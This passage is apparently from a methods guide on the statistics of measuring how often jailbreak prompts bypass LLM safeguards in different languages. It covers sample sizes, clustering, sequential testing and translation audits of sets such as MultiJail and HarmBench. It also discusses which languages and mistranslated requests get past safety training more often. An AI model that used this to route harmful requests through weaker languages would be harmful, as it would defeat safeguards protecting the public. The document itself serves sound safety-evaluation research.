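Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models ten times each at temperature 0. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Larsen's test, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, depending on the model.

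### When repeated runs count as new prompts

Monteuuis and colleagues also tested how much jailbreak success rates vary from run to run. They ran 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each (a seed fixes the random choices in a run) and report 95% Wilson intervals with n = 5,000. Using n = 5,000 treats the five runs of each prompt as if they were runs of five unrelated prompts.

At a success rate of 50%, the interval extends 1.4 points on either side. If r were 0.7, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8, so the 5,000 runs would be equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones and the margin would be 2.7 points. If every prompt gave the same result with all five seeds, the margin would be 3.1 points.

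A more serious doubt is whether the paper used 1,000 independent prompts. It describes its data as a subset of JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests. It also refers to a 10-prompt evaluation set, in which one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. With ten prompts and five seeds, the interval around a rate of 50% would run from 37% to 63% if all 50 runs were independent, and from 26% to 74% if r were 0.7.

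### Calculating the interval from repeated responses

The design effect is useful for rough calculations, but a researcher with the full data doesn't need r. If each prompt has the same number of responses in both languages, the researcher can find the gap between its failure rates in the two languages by subtracting one from the other. The standard error of the average gap is then the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. More responses per prompt make each gap less noisy but don't increase n.

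Miller recommends working with one average score per question in this way when a model answers each question several times. For questions drawn in related groups, such as translations of one problem, Miller recommends cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for similar results within a group. The same method can handle unequal numbers of responses if the researcher treats all the responses to one prompt as a group. For a single bypass rate, the researcher subtracts the overall rate from each verdict (1 or 0), adds up the results within each prompt, squares each prompt's total and sums the squares. With N responses in all,

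SE = √(sum of the squared totals) / N

The correction can nearly double the standard error. Miller applied it to an Anthropic model's results on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems that each appear in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while clustering them by problem gave 1.62, which is 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 3.5, so the 2,500 answers provided about as much information as 700 independent ones.

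When a prompt's results are similar across languages, an average over the languages is less precise than the number of responses suggests, while the difference between two languages is more precise, so a study can need a wider interval for the average and a narrower one for the difference. The average can still be more precise than the rate in one language. Neuwinger and colleagues report 95% intervals about 1.5 to 4 points wide for averages over many languages, and wider ones for English alone, which has at most 200 prompts.

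The bootstrap can handle both cases if it resamples whole prompts, with all their languages and repeated responses. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use tools, resamples whole families of scenarios, because some of its scenarios are variations on each other. Each main condition has 800 responses from 40 scenarios in 19 families. *PRISM* resamples the families 10,000 times, and notes that the large number of draws stabilises the calculation without adding any scenarios. Its Arabic results cover only six families.

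Prompts in the standard sets can overlap too. When Larsen removed exact and near duplicates from the combined prompt set, 491 of AdvBench's 520 instructions remained.

A mixed model estimates the variation between prompts directly. It's a logistic regression in which each prompt has its own baseline risk:

log odds of failure = α + β × (1 for Bengali, 0 for English) + uᵢ

The uᵢ are the prompts' departures from the average and are assumed to follow a bell curve. The language gap is β, and e^β is the odds ratio for a given prompt, which is usually further from 1 than the odds ratio from the overall bypass rates. With repeated responses, the model should also let the language gap vary from prompt to prompt. Otherwise, ten Bengali failures on one badly translated request could count as ten pieces of evidence about Bengali.

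All these methods become unreliable with few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with clustered questions and found that both cluster-robust and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely when the test was small. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every test size. They found the same problem with matched comparisons, where the Bayesian method that Arawjo criticizes did best on small tests.

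When failures are rare, the number of prompts that ever fail matters as much as the total number of prompts. Suppose one prompt out of 50 fails on all ten attempts and the others never fail, so the bypass rate is 2%. About 36% of bootstrap samples would omit that prompt, and the 95% bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 6%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one failing prompt out of 50 extends to 10.6%.

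## How many prompts a comparison needs

A researcher can use the same formulas before a study to work out how many prompts it needs. The number depends mainly on the expected bypass rates and the smallest gap worth finding. By convention, researchers plan for a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which misses a real gap of the chosen size one time in five.

### Separate prompts in each language

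If the two true rates are equal, the observed difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time, and anything larger counts as significant. If the true gap is d, the observed difference varies around d, and 80% of the time it is no more than 0.84 standard errors below d. So the study has 80% power when d equals 1.96 standard errors plus another 0.84. Solving for n, the number of prompts per language, gives a formula that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, recommend for clinical trials. With p̄ as the average of the two rates,

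n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies it to a doubling of the bypass rate.

| English rate | Other rate | Prompts per language | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 | 23 and 46 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,141 | 23 and 46 |
| 4% | 8% | 553 | 22 and 44 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 | 20 and 40 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 | 16 and 33 |

An example in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, provides a check on the formula. It applies the formula to repeat-surgery rates of 5% and 10% and gets 433 patients per group. With less rounding, the formula gives 435.

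The number of prompts needed varies almost thirtyfold between the rows, but the number of failures needed hardly changes. Detecting a doubling takes a little over 20 failures in English and twice as many in the other language, and a safer model needs more prompts to produce them. The number of failures needed depends more on the size of the gap. When failures are rare, detecting a rate ratio of R takes about 7.85 × (1 + R) / (R − 1)² English failures, which is 8 for a tripling and 79 for a 50% increase. If the English rate is 4%, a tripling takes about 180 prompts per language to detect and a 50% increase takes about 1,860.

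These figures are for the large-sample test. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and needs about 600 prompts per language to distinguish a 4% bypass rate from an 8% one.

### Matched prompts

With matched prompts, the sample size depends on the discordant share ψ, the proportion of prompts that fail in one language only. The same reasoning gives

n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − d²)]² / d²

For bypass rates of 4% and 8%, the difference d is 0.04. If 6% of prompts are discordant, the study needs 292 prompts, about half as many as with separate sets.

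ψ is usually unknown in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its limits. ψ can't be smaller than the gap between the two rates, here 4%, and it reaches 11.4% if failures in the two languages are unrelated. The required number of prompts rises from 194 to 555 over that range. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study in Nairobi, made the most cautious assumption, that the two tests would never miss the same patient. For rates of 4% and 8%, that assumption gives 587 prompts.

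A researcher can instead start with a moderate guess and count the discordant prompts partway through, without looking at which language each one failed in. The count shows whether the study needs more prompts without revealing which language has the higher bypass rate.

The formula suits the large-sample and mid-p versions of McNemar's test. Fagerland and colleagues found that mid-p needs at most three more pairs than the large-sample version for the same power, while the exact test has considerably less power than either.

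### What common sample sizes can detect

Most researchers already have a prompt set and want to know how small a difference they can detect with it. The next table gives the lowest bypass rate in the other language that a study has an 80% chance of distinguishing from the English rate, if each language is tested with separate prompts.

| English rate | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
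|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 10% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| 4% | 23% | 16% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 16% |
| 20% | 46% | 38% | 32% | 28% |

With 50 prompts and an English rate of 1%, a study can reliably detect only about a seventeenfold increase. Even 500 prompts aren't enough to reliably detect a doubling of that rate. The entries for small samples and low rates are slightly optimistic because the bell-curve approximation is poor there.

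Testing the same prompts in both languages helps somewhat. If three-quarters of the prompts that bypass safeguards in English also do so in the other language, 200 matched prompts can distinguish a 4% bypass rate in English from a 9.3% rate in the other language. Without matching, the second rate would have to be 11.5%.

Many published comparisons are in this range. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models on 250 prompts each and, using unpaired tests, found significant differences between 14 of the 21 pairs. With 250 separate prompts per model, such tests can reliably distinguish a 10% bypass rate only from a rate of about 19% or more, so some of the other seven pairs could still differ substantially. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reports that practitioners are commonly advised to build test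 suites of 10 to 50 cases, which is too few for most comparisons of bypass rates. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that underpowered experiments were already common in language technology research generally.

### Planning for a precise estimate

A study with 80% power to detect a doubling may still give a wide interval for the ratio. In *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power*, Rothman and Greenland (2018) therefore suggest choosing the interval's width and calculating the study size from it.

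For the log interval to run from R/1.5 to R × 1.5, where R is the estimated ratio, the standard error of log R must be ln(1.5)/1.96, or 0.207. If both languages have k failures and failures are rare, the standard error is about √(2/k), so k must be 47. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures, and collecting 47 per language takes about 4,700 prompts in each at a bypass rate of 1% and 1,200 at 4%. An interval within a factor of 2 needs 16 failures in each language, and one within a factor of 1.25 needs 155. With matched prompts, 24 failures per language are enough for a factor of 1.5 if half of them are on the same requests in both languages.

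Metcalfe (2011), in *Holding onto power*, objects that planning by interval width can leave a study with only 50% power. If the true ratio is 2 and the interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, the lower limit will be above 1 only when the estimate is above 2, which happens about half the time. Such a study would have about 12 failures in English and 24 in the other language, roughly half the number needed for 80% power.

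Whether the objection holds depends on the interval width chosen. If the true ratio is 2, an interval that extends a factor of 1.5 either side of the estimate requires about 35 failures in English and 70 in the other language, which gives about 92% power. A researcher can calculate how many prompts the chosen width and the desired power each require, and use the larger number.

### Showing that two rates are nearly equal

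Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of equality. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 medical reports that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the claim of equivalence was based on a non-significant test for a difference.

Equivalence testing assumes that the gap between two bypass rates is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first chooses a margin M, the smallest gap that would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure that uses two one-sided tests, one for a gap of M or more in each direction. If both tests reject such a gap at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M.

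If the true rate is p in both languages, the number of prompts needed per language for 80% power is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × p(1 − p) / M²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the study can fail at either end of the range, so the 20% chance of failure is split equally between the two ends. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use this formula. For a success rate of 85% and a margin of 10 points, it gives 219 patients per group, the same as a worked example from UC Davis Health.

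When both bypass rates are 4%, ruling out a gap of 2 points takes 1,644 prompts per language with a 90% interval, or about 2,000 with a 95% interval. If both languages use matched prompts and outcomes differ between languages for 3% of them, about 640 prompts are enough with a 90% interval. A set of 200 separate prompts per language, the size of HarmBench's standard set, can rule out only gaps of about 5.7 points or more. If the English rate is 4%, a gap that large would mean the other language's rate is more than double.

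These calculations assume that the rates are exactly equal. If the true rates were 4% and 5%, the study would need more than 5,300 separate prompts per language to show that the gap is below 2 points. The margin also needs to suit the base rate, since a 2-point increase would triple the bypass rate of a model that fails 1% of the time in English. For that model, a margin of half a point requires about 6,800 prompts per language.

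### Dividing 5,000 responses

A fixed budget forces a choice between more prompts, more responses to each prompt and more languages. For matched prompts, Miller gives the variance of the gap, which with m responses per prompt in each language is

(ω² + s/m) / n

Here ω² is the variance of the true gap across prompts, and s is the variance between responses to the same prompt, summed over the two languages. Suppose the bypass rates are 4% and 8%, 6% of prompts are discordant when tested once in each language, and 70% of the variance of a single response comes from differences between prompts. Then s is 0.0336 and ω² is 0.0248. The table shows the resulting 95% margins of error for the gap between English and one other language.

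| Languages, including English | Prompts | Responses per prompt in each language | Total responses | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 5,000 | ±0.9 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 2 | 5,000 | ±1.1 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 5,000 | ±1.6 |
| 2 | 250 | 10 | 5,000 | ±2.1 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 5,000 | ±2.1 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 400 | ±3.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 12 | 4,800 | ±2.3 |

One response per prompt is best as long as new prompts cost nothing. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for another measure. Ten responses to each of 250 prompts in two languages give about the same margin of error as one response to each of 500 prompts in ten languages. Both designs use 5,000 responses, so a researcher could compare nine languages with English, instead of one, for the same money.

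Repeating prompts is useful when no more are available. With 200 prompts, going from one response per prompt to 12 narrows the margin of error from 3.3 to 2.3 points, although no number of repeats could bring it below 2.2. Repeats help more when estimating the gap between languages than when estimating a single language's rate, because matching the prompts has already removed much of the variation between them. In this example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the gap by 35%, but the interval for either rate by only 16%.

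Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs can narrow the confidence interval around a single score, using 99 coding problems, 16 models and five runs per problem. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures.

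Zhou and colleagues also work out the best number of repeats when prompts cost money. Applied to a language gap, their formula becomes

m = √((s / ω²) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a pair of responses))

If writing a prompt, translating it and checking the translation costs 25 times as much as a judged pair of responses, one in each language, the best number of pairs per prompt under the assumptions above is about six. A slightly different number does little harm, because the margin of error changes slowly around the best value. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating the variances with a pilot of two or three runs per problem.

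All of this assumes the researcher wants to generalise to other requests of the same kind. If the researcher only wants to measure the gap on these 200 requests, ω² drops out of the formula, and 12 responses per prompt give a margin of about 0.7 points. A study should state which of these two gaps its interval is for. For classifying individual prompts rather than estimating an average, Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

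*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures how often repeated runs on the same task disagree, and calculates a narrower interval if they rarely do. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, the method reduced the median interval width by 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling.

### Stopping when a gap appears

Testing prompts in batches and stopping as soon as the gap becomes significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each look at the data is another chance for one. If the rates are equal and a researcher tests for a gap at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Turner, Ly and Grünwald cite a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

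Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*) simulated a trial in which both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. With 142 patients per group, the difference was not significant. After one more patient per group, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, with a p-value of 0.042. At the end of the trial, one group was still 16 successes ahead, but the p-value had risen to 0.212. A researcher who stopped at 143 patients per group would have reported an 11-point difference in success rates, although the true rates were equal.

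Group sequential designs allow a planned number of looks at the data and use a stricter threshold for each. With five looks, Pocock's version requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. The O'Brien-Fleming version is very strict at the early looks, which leaves a final threshold of about 0.04, so a study that runs to the end loses little power. Stopping because a significant gap has become unlikely doesn't raise the false positive rate, but it reduces power.

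A researcher who doesn't want to fix the number of looks in advance can use a running score called an e-value and check it after every prompt. For matched prompts, the score can be based on the same coin-toss reasoning as McNemar's test. Suppose the researcher expects five prompts that fail only in Bengali for each one that fails only in English. The score starts at 1. Each Bengali-only failure multiplies it by 5/3 (the expected share of 5/6, divided by the 1/2 expected if the rates were equal), and each English-only failure multiplies it by 1/3. Prompts with the same result in both languages leave it unchanged.

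If the languages are equally risky, the average multiplier is (5/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever the researcher chooses to stop. Ten Bengali-only failures and two English-only ones give a score of 18, just short of the threshold. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.039 for the same counts, so a method that lets the researcher stop at any time requires stronger evidence. The researcher must choose the multipliers before seeing the data.

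*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (Turner, Ly and Grünwald, 2021) constructs e-values for two separate samples. Many runs in its simulations stopped early, so the average number of observations was similar to what a study planned around Fisher's test would need. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) extends the method to intervals for the difference, the rate ratio and the odds ratio that remain valid under any stopping rule.

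Another approach is to stop collecting responses when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the size of the gap. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine tests, each planned with about 200 items and ten repeats per item, it would have cut the number of responses by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

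Those tests stopped once the interval was less than 5 points wide, which is too coarse to separate low failure rates such as 4% and 8%. A run of refusals also narrows the interval early, so the software can stop before a rare failure appears. To guard against this, Pilditch multiplies the interval width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine tests triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch checked it separately.

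### When prompts or translators are scarce

If a study can't reach the planned size, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the largest feasible sample and judging whether the study is still worthwhile. For a language comparison, this could mean stating before the test that 100 separate prompts can detect a rise from a 4% bypass rate only if the rate reaches at least 16%.

English prompts are plentiful, but the need for translation often limits the number of prompts in other languages. If native speakers wrote the prompts in the other language and there are no English originals to match, extra English prompts can make up for some of the shortage. Detecting a difference between bypass rates of 4% and 8% takes 553 prompts in each language, but only about 316 in the other language if the English set is four times as large. Even if the researcher knew the English rate exactly,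 the study would still need about 234 prompts in the other language. Using extra English prompts works only if both sets contain the same kinds of request.

When there are no more requests to add, different wordings of the existing ones may be more useful than exact repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed a general-knowledge test in which differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. The paper's budget plan therefore used all 200 available questions before adding new prompt wordings. Intervals that ignored the effect of wording had 91% and 93% coverage at the two smallest budgets. In a language study, each new wording has to be translated, but it doesn't require a new harmful request.

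Hickey and colleagues also suggest measuring an outcome that occurs more often. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, for example, takes only 199 prompts per language. To get higher rates, a researcher could use a stronger attack or count a request as a bypass if any of ten responses complies. Either change means estimating a different gap between languages, which may be larger or smaller than the gap for a single plain request. Counting any of ten responses also requires equal numbers of responses on both sides of the comparison, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends.

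Several teams can also pool their results if they use the same model version, judge and success criterion, and each translates a different set of requests. Four teams with 140 separate prompts each per language would have enough data to detect a difference between bypass rates of 4% and 8%, which none of them could do reliably alone. The pooled estimate is fair only if every team releases its counts, including teams that found no gap.

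## Choosing and translating the prompts

The intervals so far account for random variation in which prompts were drawn from the population, but not for requests that could never have been drawn or translations that changed a request's meaning.

### What population a prompt set represents

*New Report* (2026), a summary of work by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a science test on which some pairs of models differed significantly on the test's own questions but not across the wider set of similar questions. Similarly, a difference in bypass rates between languages can be clear for 200 particular requests but uncertain for others like them.

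We can define the population that a set of prompts represents only if we know how the prompts were produced. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reports that the researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions for AdvBench, then repeatedly showed five of them, chosen at random, to a model without safety training, which wrote ten new ones each time. An interval calculated from AdvBench therefore applies to the prompts that model would write from the same 50 examples. Deng and colleagues chose most of MultiJail's prompts by their harmlessness scores and topic tags, and kept only the first sentence of each conversation. Neither set is a random sample of the requests made by people who intend harm.

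A random draw from a fixed list does support conclusions about the rest of that list. If a researcher draws n prompts from a list of N, the standard error for the whole list is the usual one multiplied by

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

Treating AdvBench's 520 instructions as a finite population narrows the interval from a sample of 200 by about 21%. Testing all 520 leaves the randomness of the responses as the only source of uncertainty. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) also treat a benchmark as a finite population. They use earlier models' results to choose the most informative questions, and match the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries. They measured accuracy, so the saving may be different for rare failures.

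Confidence intervals don't account for differences between the listed prompts and real misuse. A researcher who generalizes from the list therefore has to argue that the listed requests resemble real ones.

### Near-duplicates

A list can contain far fewer distinct requests than prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench. At a threshold of 0.99, more than 11% of the prompts were almost exact copies, and at 0.95 more than 45% were near-identical to at least one other. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85. These figures depend heavily on the definition of a duplicate, since Larsen's screening removed only 29 of AdvBench's 520 instructions.

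Near-duplicate prompts tend to fail together, as repeated responses to one prompt do. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 AdvBench instructions that mention a bomb. Suppose a translator chooses a word for "bomb" that the model doesn't recognise as dangerous, and the model complies with those 24 requests and no others. The bypass rate is then 4.6%, with a Wilson interval of 3.1% to 6.8% if the prompts are independent. Treating the 24 as one cluster raises the standard error from 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, because one word choice caused every bypass. A researcher can keep one prompt from each group of near-duplicates or treat each group as a cluster.

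### Harm types and their weights

A bypass rate is an average over harm types, weighted by the number of prompts of each type. Suppose the gap between two languages is 15 points for computer intrusion and zero for everything else. Intrusion makes up 40 of HarmBench's 200 standard prompts, so the overall gap would be 3 points. If half the prompts concerned intrusion, it would be 7.5 points.

Stratified sampling draws a set number of prompts at random from each harm type, so the mix doesn't depend on chance. A simple random draw of 50 HarmBench requests would contain 10 intrusion requests on average, but usually anywhere from 5 to 15. Matched prompts give both languages the same requests, so an uneven draw can't create a gap in bypass rates where none exists, but it can change the size of a real one.

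Sometimes a researcher wants more prompts of one type than its share of the population, for instance to study that type separately. The overall gap then needs weights. For harm type h, let W be its share of the target population, d the average gap, s the standard deviation of the gaps for individual prompts and n the number of prompts:

gap = Σ W_h × d_h

SE = √(Σ W_h² × s_h² / n_h)

With 25 intrusion requests and 25 others, the unweighted gap in the example is 7.5 points. Weighting the two groups by 0.2 and 0.8 brings it back to 3 points. The mix of requests in real misuse is usually unknown, so the study has to choose the weights and should state them.

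### Harmless requests and English wording

Some prompts in sets of harmful prompts aren't harmful. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate MultiJail's 315 English prompts by their wording alone, and it rated 45 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One prompt, which native speakers had also noticed, is a request for advice on how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Chouldechova and colleagues found requests for tips on using adult dating apps in a set meant to break providers' rules. Models answered 80% to 94% of the plain requests in some of that set's categories.

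If the judge counts every answer as a bypass, harmless requests raise both bypass rates and shrink the ratio between them. Suppose 45 of 315 prompts are harmless and the model answers them all, while its bypass rates on the other 270 are 4% in English and 8% in Swahili. The measured rates are then 17.7% and 21.1%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2 and the difference from 4 points to 3.4. Harmless requests can also create a gap if the model is generally more cautious in one language. It then refuses more of them in that language, which looks like stronger protection against harm.

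Prompts written in English may also work best in English. A tester who rewrites a prompt until it gets past a model in English selects wording that suits English, and translation may lose the effect. This makes English look less safe than it would with fresh prompts. Zhang and colleagues judged it unlikely that English authorship explains why some models were most vulnerable in English, because the pattern depends on the model family and recurs in XSafety, a separate multilingual prompt set. The difference between families is the better argument, because all the models were given the same prompts. XSafety's prompts were also written in English, so it doesn't test the explanation independently.

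### Translation, adaptation and native writing

Researchers can put requests into another language in three ways, and each measures a somewhat different gap.

| Design | Held fixed | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, by machine or person | The request and its details | Accuracy, fluency, and how familiar the details are to speakers |
| Adaptation to local context | The harmful aim and the form of the request | Names, places and institutions, and sometimes severity |
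| Native writing | The harm categories | The requests themselves |

Translating a prompt is the closest one can get to asking the same question in two languages, and it allows a matched analysis. But *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. A good human translator can prevent some of this. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers drew harmful responses 75.8% of the time in conversations with several turns, compared with 59.8% for automatically translated prompts. The paper suggests that the machine translations garbled some isiZulu requests, which would make the models look safer in isiZulu than they are. But the 16-point difference doesn't measure translation quality alone, because the native speakers also chose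 their own conversational strategies, and some were better at this than others.

Adaptation replaces foreign details with local ones. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with templates. They removed the harmful words from each request, translated the rest, and filled the gaps with either generic terms or local ones, such as the names of organisations or events. The surrounding wording stayed the same. The two versions got past the models' safeguards about equally often, but on partly different requests, which a comparison of overall rates alone would miss. Of the requests that succeeded in either version, only 40% to 45% succeeded in both, so if each version succeeded on ten requests, they would share about six.

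Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that local details can also make a request more serious than the original. In their check, native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, though most languages had only one or two raters.

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested two paraphrases of each translated template. On one of their two prompt sets, the paraphrases succeeded more often than the main translation against all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. The requests in that set relied on elaborate framing, which a paraphrase can change. The paraphrases had no such advantage on HarmBench, where requests are short and direct. For elaborate prompts, the choice of wording in a translation can therefore shift the bypass rate by as much as a modest gap between languages.

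Prompts written originally in the tested language don't need to be translated into it. For *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) collected 2,951 short prompts written in Albanian, with at least 200 in each of 11 categories and a rule against duplicates. The set is well suited to measuring how often a model fails on Albanian requests, although it leaves out dialect and slang. It is less suited to comparing that rate with the rate in English, because a separate English set would contain different requests and the English versions supplied with the prompts are unedited machine translations.

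A study could combine prompts originally written in English with prompts originally written in Albanian. Suppose that using Albanian instead of English changes the bypass rate by L points, and that a prompt succeeds A points more often in its original language. The Albanian rate minus the English rate is then L − A for the English prompts and L + A for the Albanian prompts, and the average of the two is L. This works if the two sets contain similar requests and translation lowers the bypass rate by about the same amount in each direction.

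### Separating language from setting in Korean

A prompt adapted into Korean differs from its English original in both language and setting. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *ROK-FORTRESS*. They took 670 requests that mention particular places, people or institutions and prepared each in four versions: English or Korean, with an American or a Korean setting. Another 565 requests had no local references and needed only an English and a Korean version. Native Korean speakers made the adaptations and translated them back into English as a check.

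The study scored each response from 0 to 100 by how much harmful content it contained, weighted by severity, so the results aren't bypass rates. Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average. Switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4 points. A study with only the original English prompts and the fully adapted Korean ones couldn't have separated the two effects.

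The language effect was similar across harm types, from 7.9 points for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats to 12.9 for leaks of sensitive information. Weighting the four types by their number of prompts without local references gives an average of 10.6 points, and weighting them equally gives 11.2, so the mix of harm types hardly changes the average here. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language effect was 7 to 8 points smaller with a Korean setting than with an American one.

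Most of the apparent safety in Korean may come from how testers developed the prompts. The testers had repeatedly refined them against models such as GPT, Claude and Llama, using role-play and other disguises. Lee and colleagues then reduced each prompt to a direct request of one or two sentences and counted how often the models complied. Averaged over all 14 models, compliance was only 0.9 points lower in Korean. But it was 4.5 points lower in Korean for the five closed models from American companies and 6.0 points higher for five open models.

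The 10 points and the 0.9 points come from different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The reversal among open models more likely comes from removing the disguises. The change of measure doesn't explain it, because those models had also refused more often in Korean when the prompts were disguised. The results also depend on how the adapted prompts are made. Lee and colleagues cite another Korean project, CAGE, in which adapted prompts succeeded more often than direct translations.

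### The audit of MultiJail's translations

MultiJail's translations should be among the better ones, since native speakers produced them and Deng and colleagues aimed for a pass rate above 97% on the sample they checked. Zhang and colleagues audited the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. For each language, a native speaker compared all 315 translations (945 in total) with the English originals and rated them from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent), where 2 meant that errors changed or obscured the meaning.

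Forty pairs (4.2%) were poor or unintelligible, and another 66 had notable problems, such as clumsy grammar or a partial loss of meaning, bringing the total to 11%. Each language had only one rater, so the audit couldn't measure agreement between speakers. It also didn't cover the other six translated languages.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated a gap for each prompt in each language, using a statistical model that allows for how hard the prompt is in English and how the language affects prompts in general. A positive gap means that models failed on the prompt more often than expected. The gaps had correlations of about −0.10 with automatic translation quality scores, so translation quality measured this way explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. The correlation with native speakers' ratings was even weaker, at −0.01.

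But poor translations were more common among the largest gaps. The 50 largest included six severe mistranslations, while about two would be expected by chance. The average gap was 0.58 for prompts rated 1 or 2, compared with 0.13 for those rated 4 or 5. The table shows four of the six mistranslations.

| Language | English request | What the translation asked | Estimated gap | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
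| Bengali | Hot-wire a car | How to warm a car | 8.2 | 43% |
| Bengali | Sell drugs to children | Which medicine to sell to children | 5.2 | 70% |
| Chinese | Drug someone's drink | How to secretly drink someone's drink | 1.8 | 91% |
| Bengali | Attack a country with nuclear weapons | Which country to let build nuclear weapons | 1.3 | 69% |

These results are compatible with the 1% figure. Bad translations were rare, so they could account for only a small part of the variation across all prompts, even if each had a large effect. Errors can also have opposite effects, since a softened request gets an answer, while a garbled one may get a refusal or a question about what the user meant.

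Mistranslation may not fully explain even the largest gaps. The hot-wiring request had a gap of 7.9 in Thai, although the Thai version isn't one of the six severe mistranslations. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with excellent translations and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One of the 12 was a request for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

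Automatic scores are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese.

### Five bad translations out of fifty

One mistranslated prompt has more influence in a smaller set. Models failed 57% of the time on the Bengali request about warming a car. That prompt adds 0.2 points to the Bengali bypass rate in a set of 315 prompts, but 1.1 points in a set of 50. Small sets also have few genuine failures, so a few false ones can outnumber them. A larger set reduces the bias only if a smaller share of its translations are bad. If 10% are bad whatever the set's size, the average bias stays the same, and the narrower interval makes a false gap look more certain.

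At the audit's rate of 4.2%, a set of 50 translations would contain about two poor or unintelligible ones on average, and five or more about 6% of the time. A typical set would contain five or six translations with a notable problem of any kind.

The next table shows what five bad translations could do to a test of 50 matched prompts. In each case, the model gave safe answers to all five prompts in English. "Softened" means the translation asked something harmless, the model answered, and a judge working from the English original counted the answer as a failure. "Garbled" means the model couldn't understand the request and gave no harmful answer.

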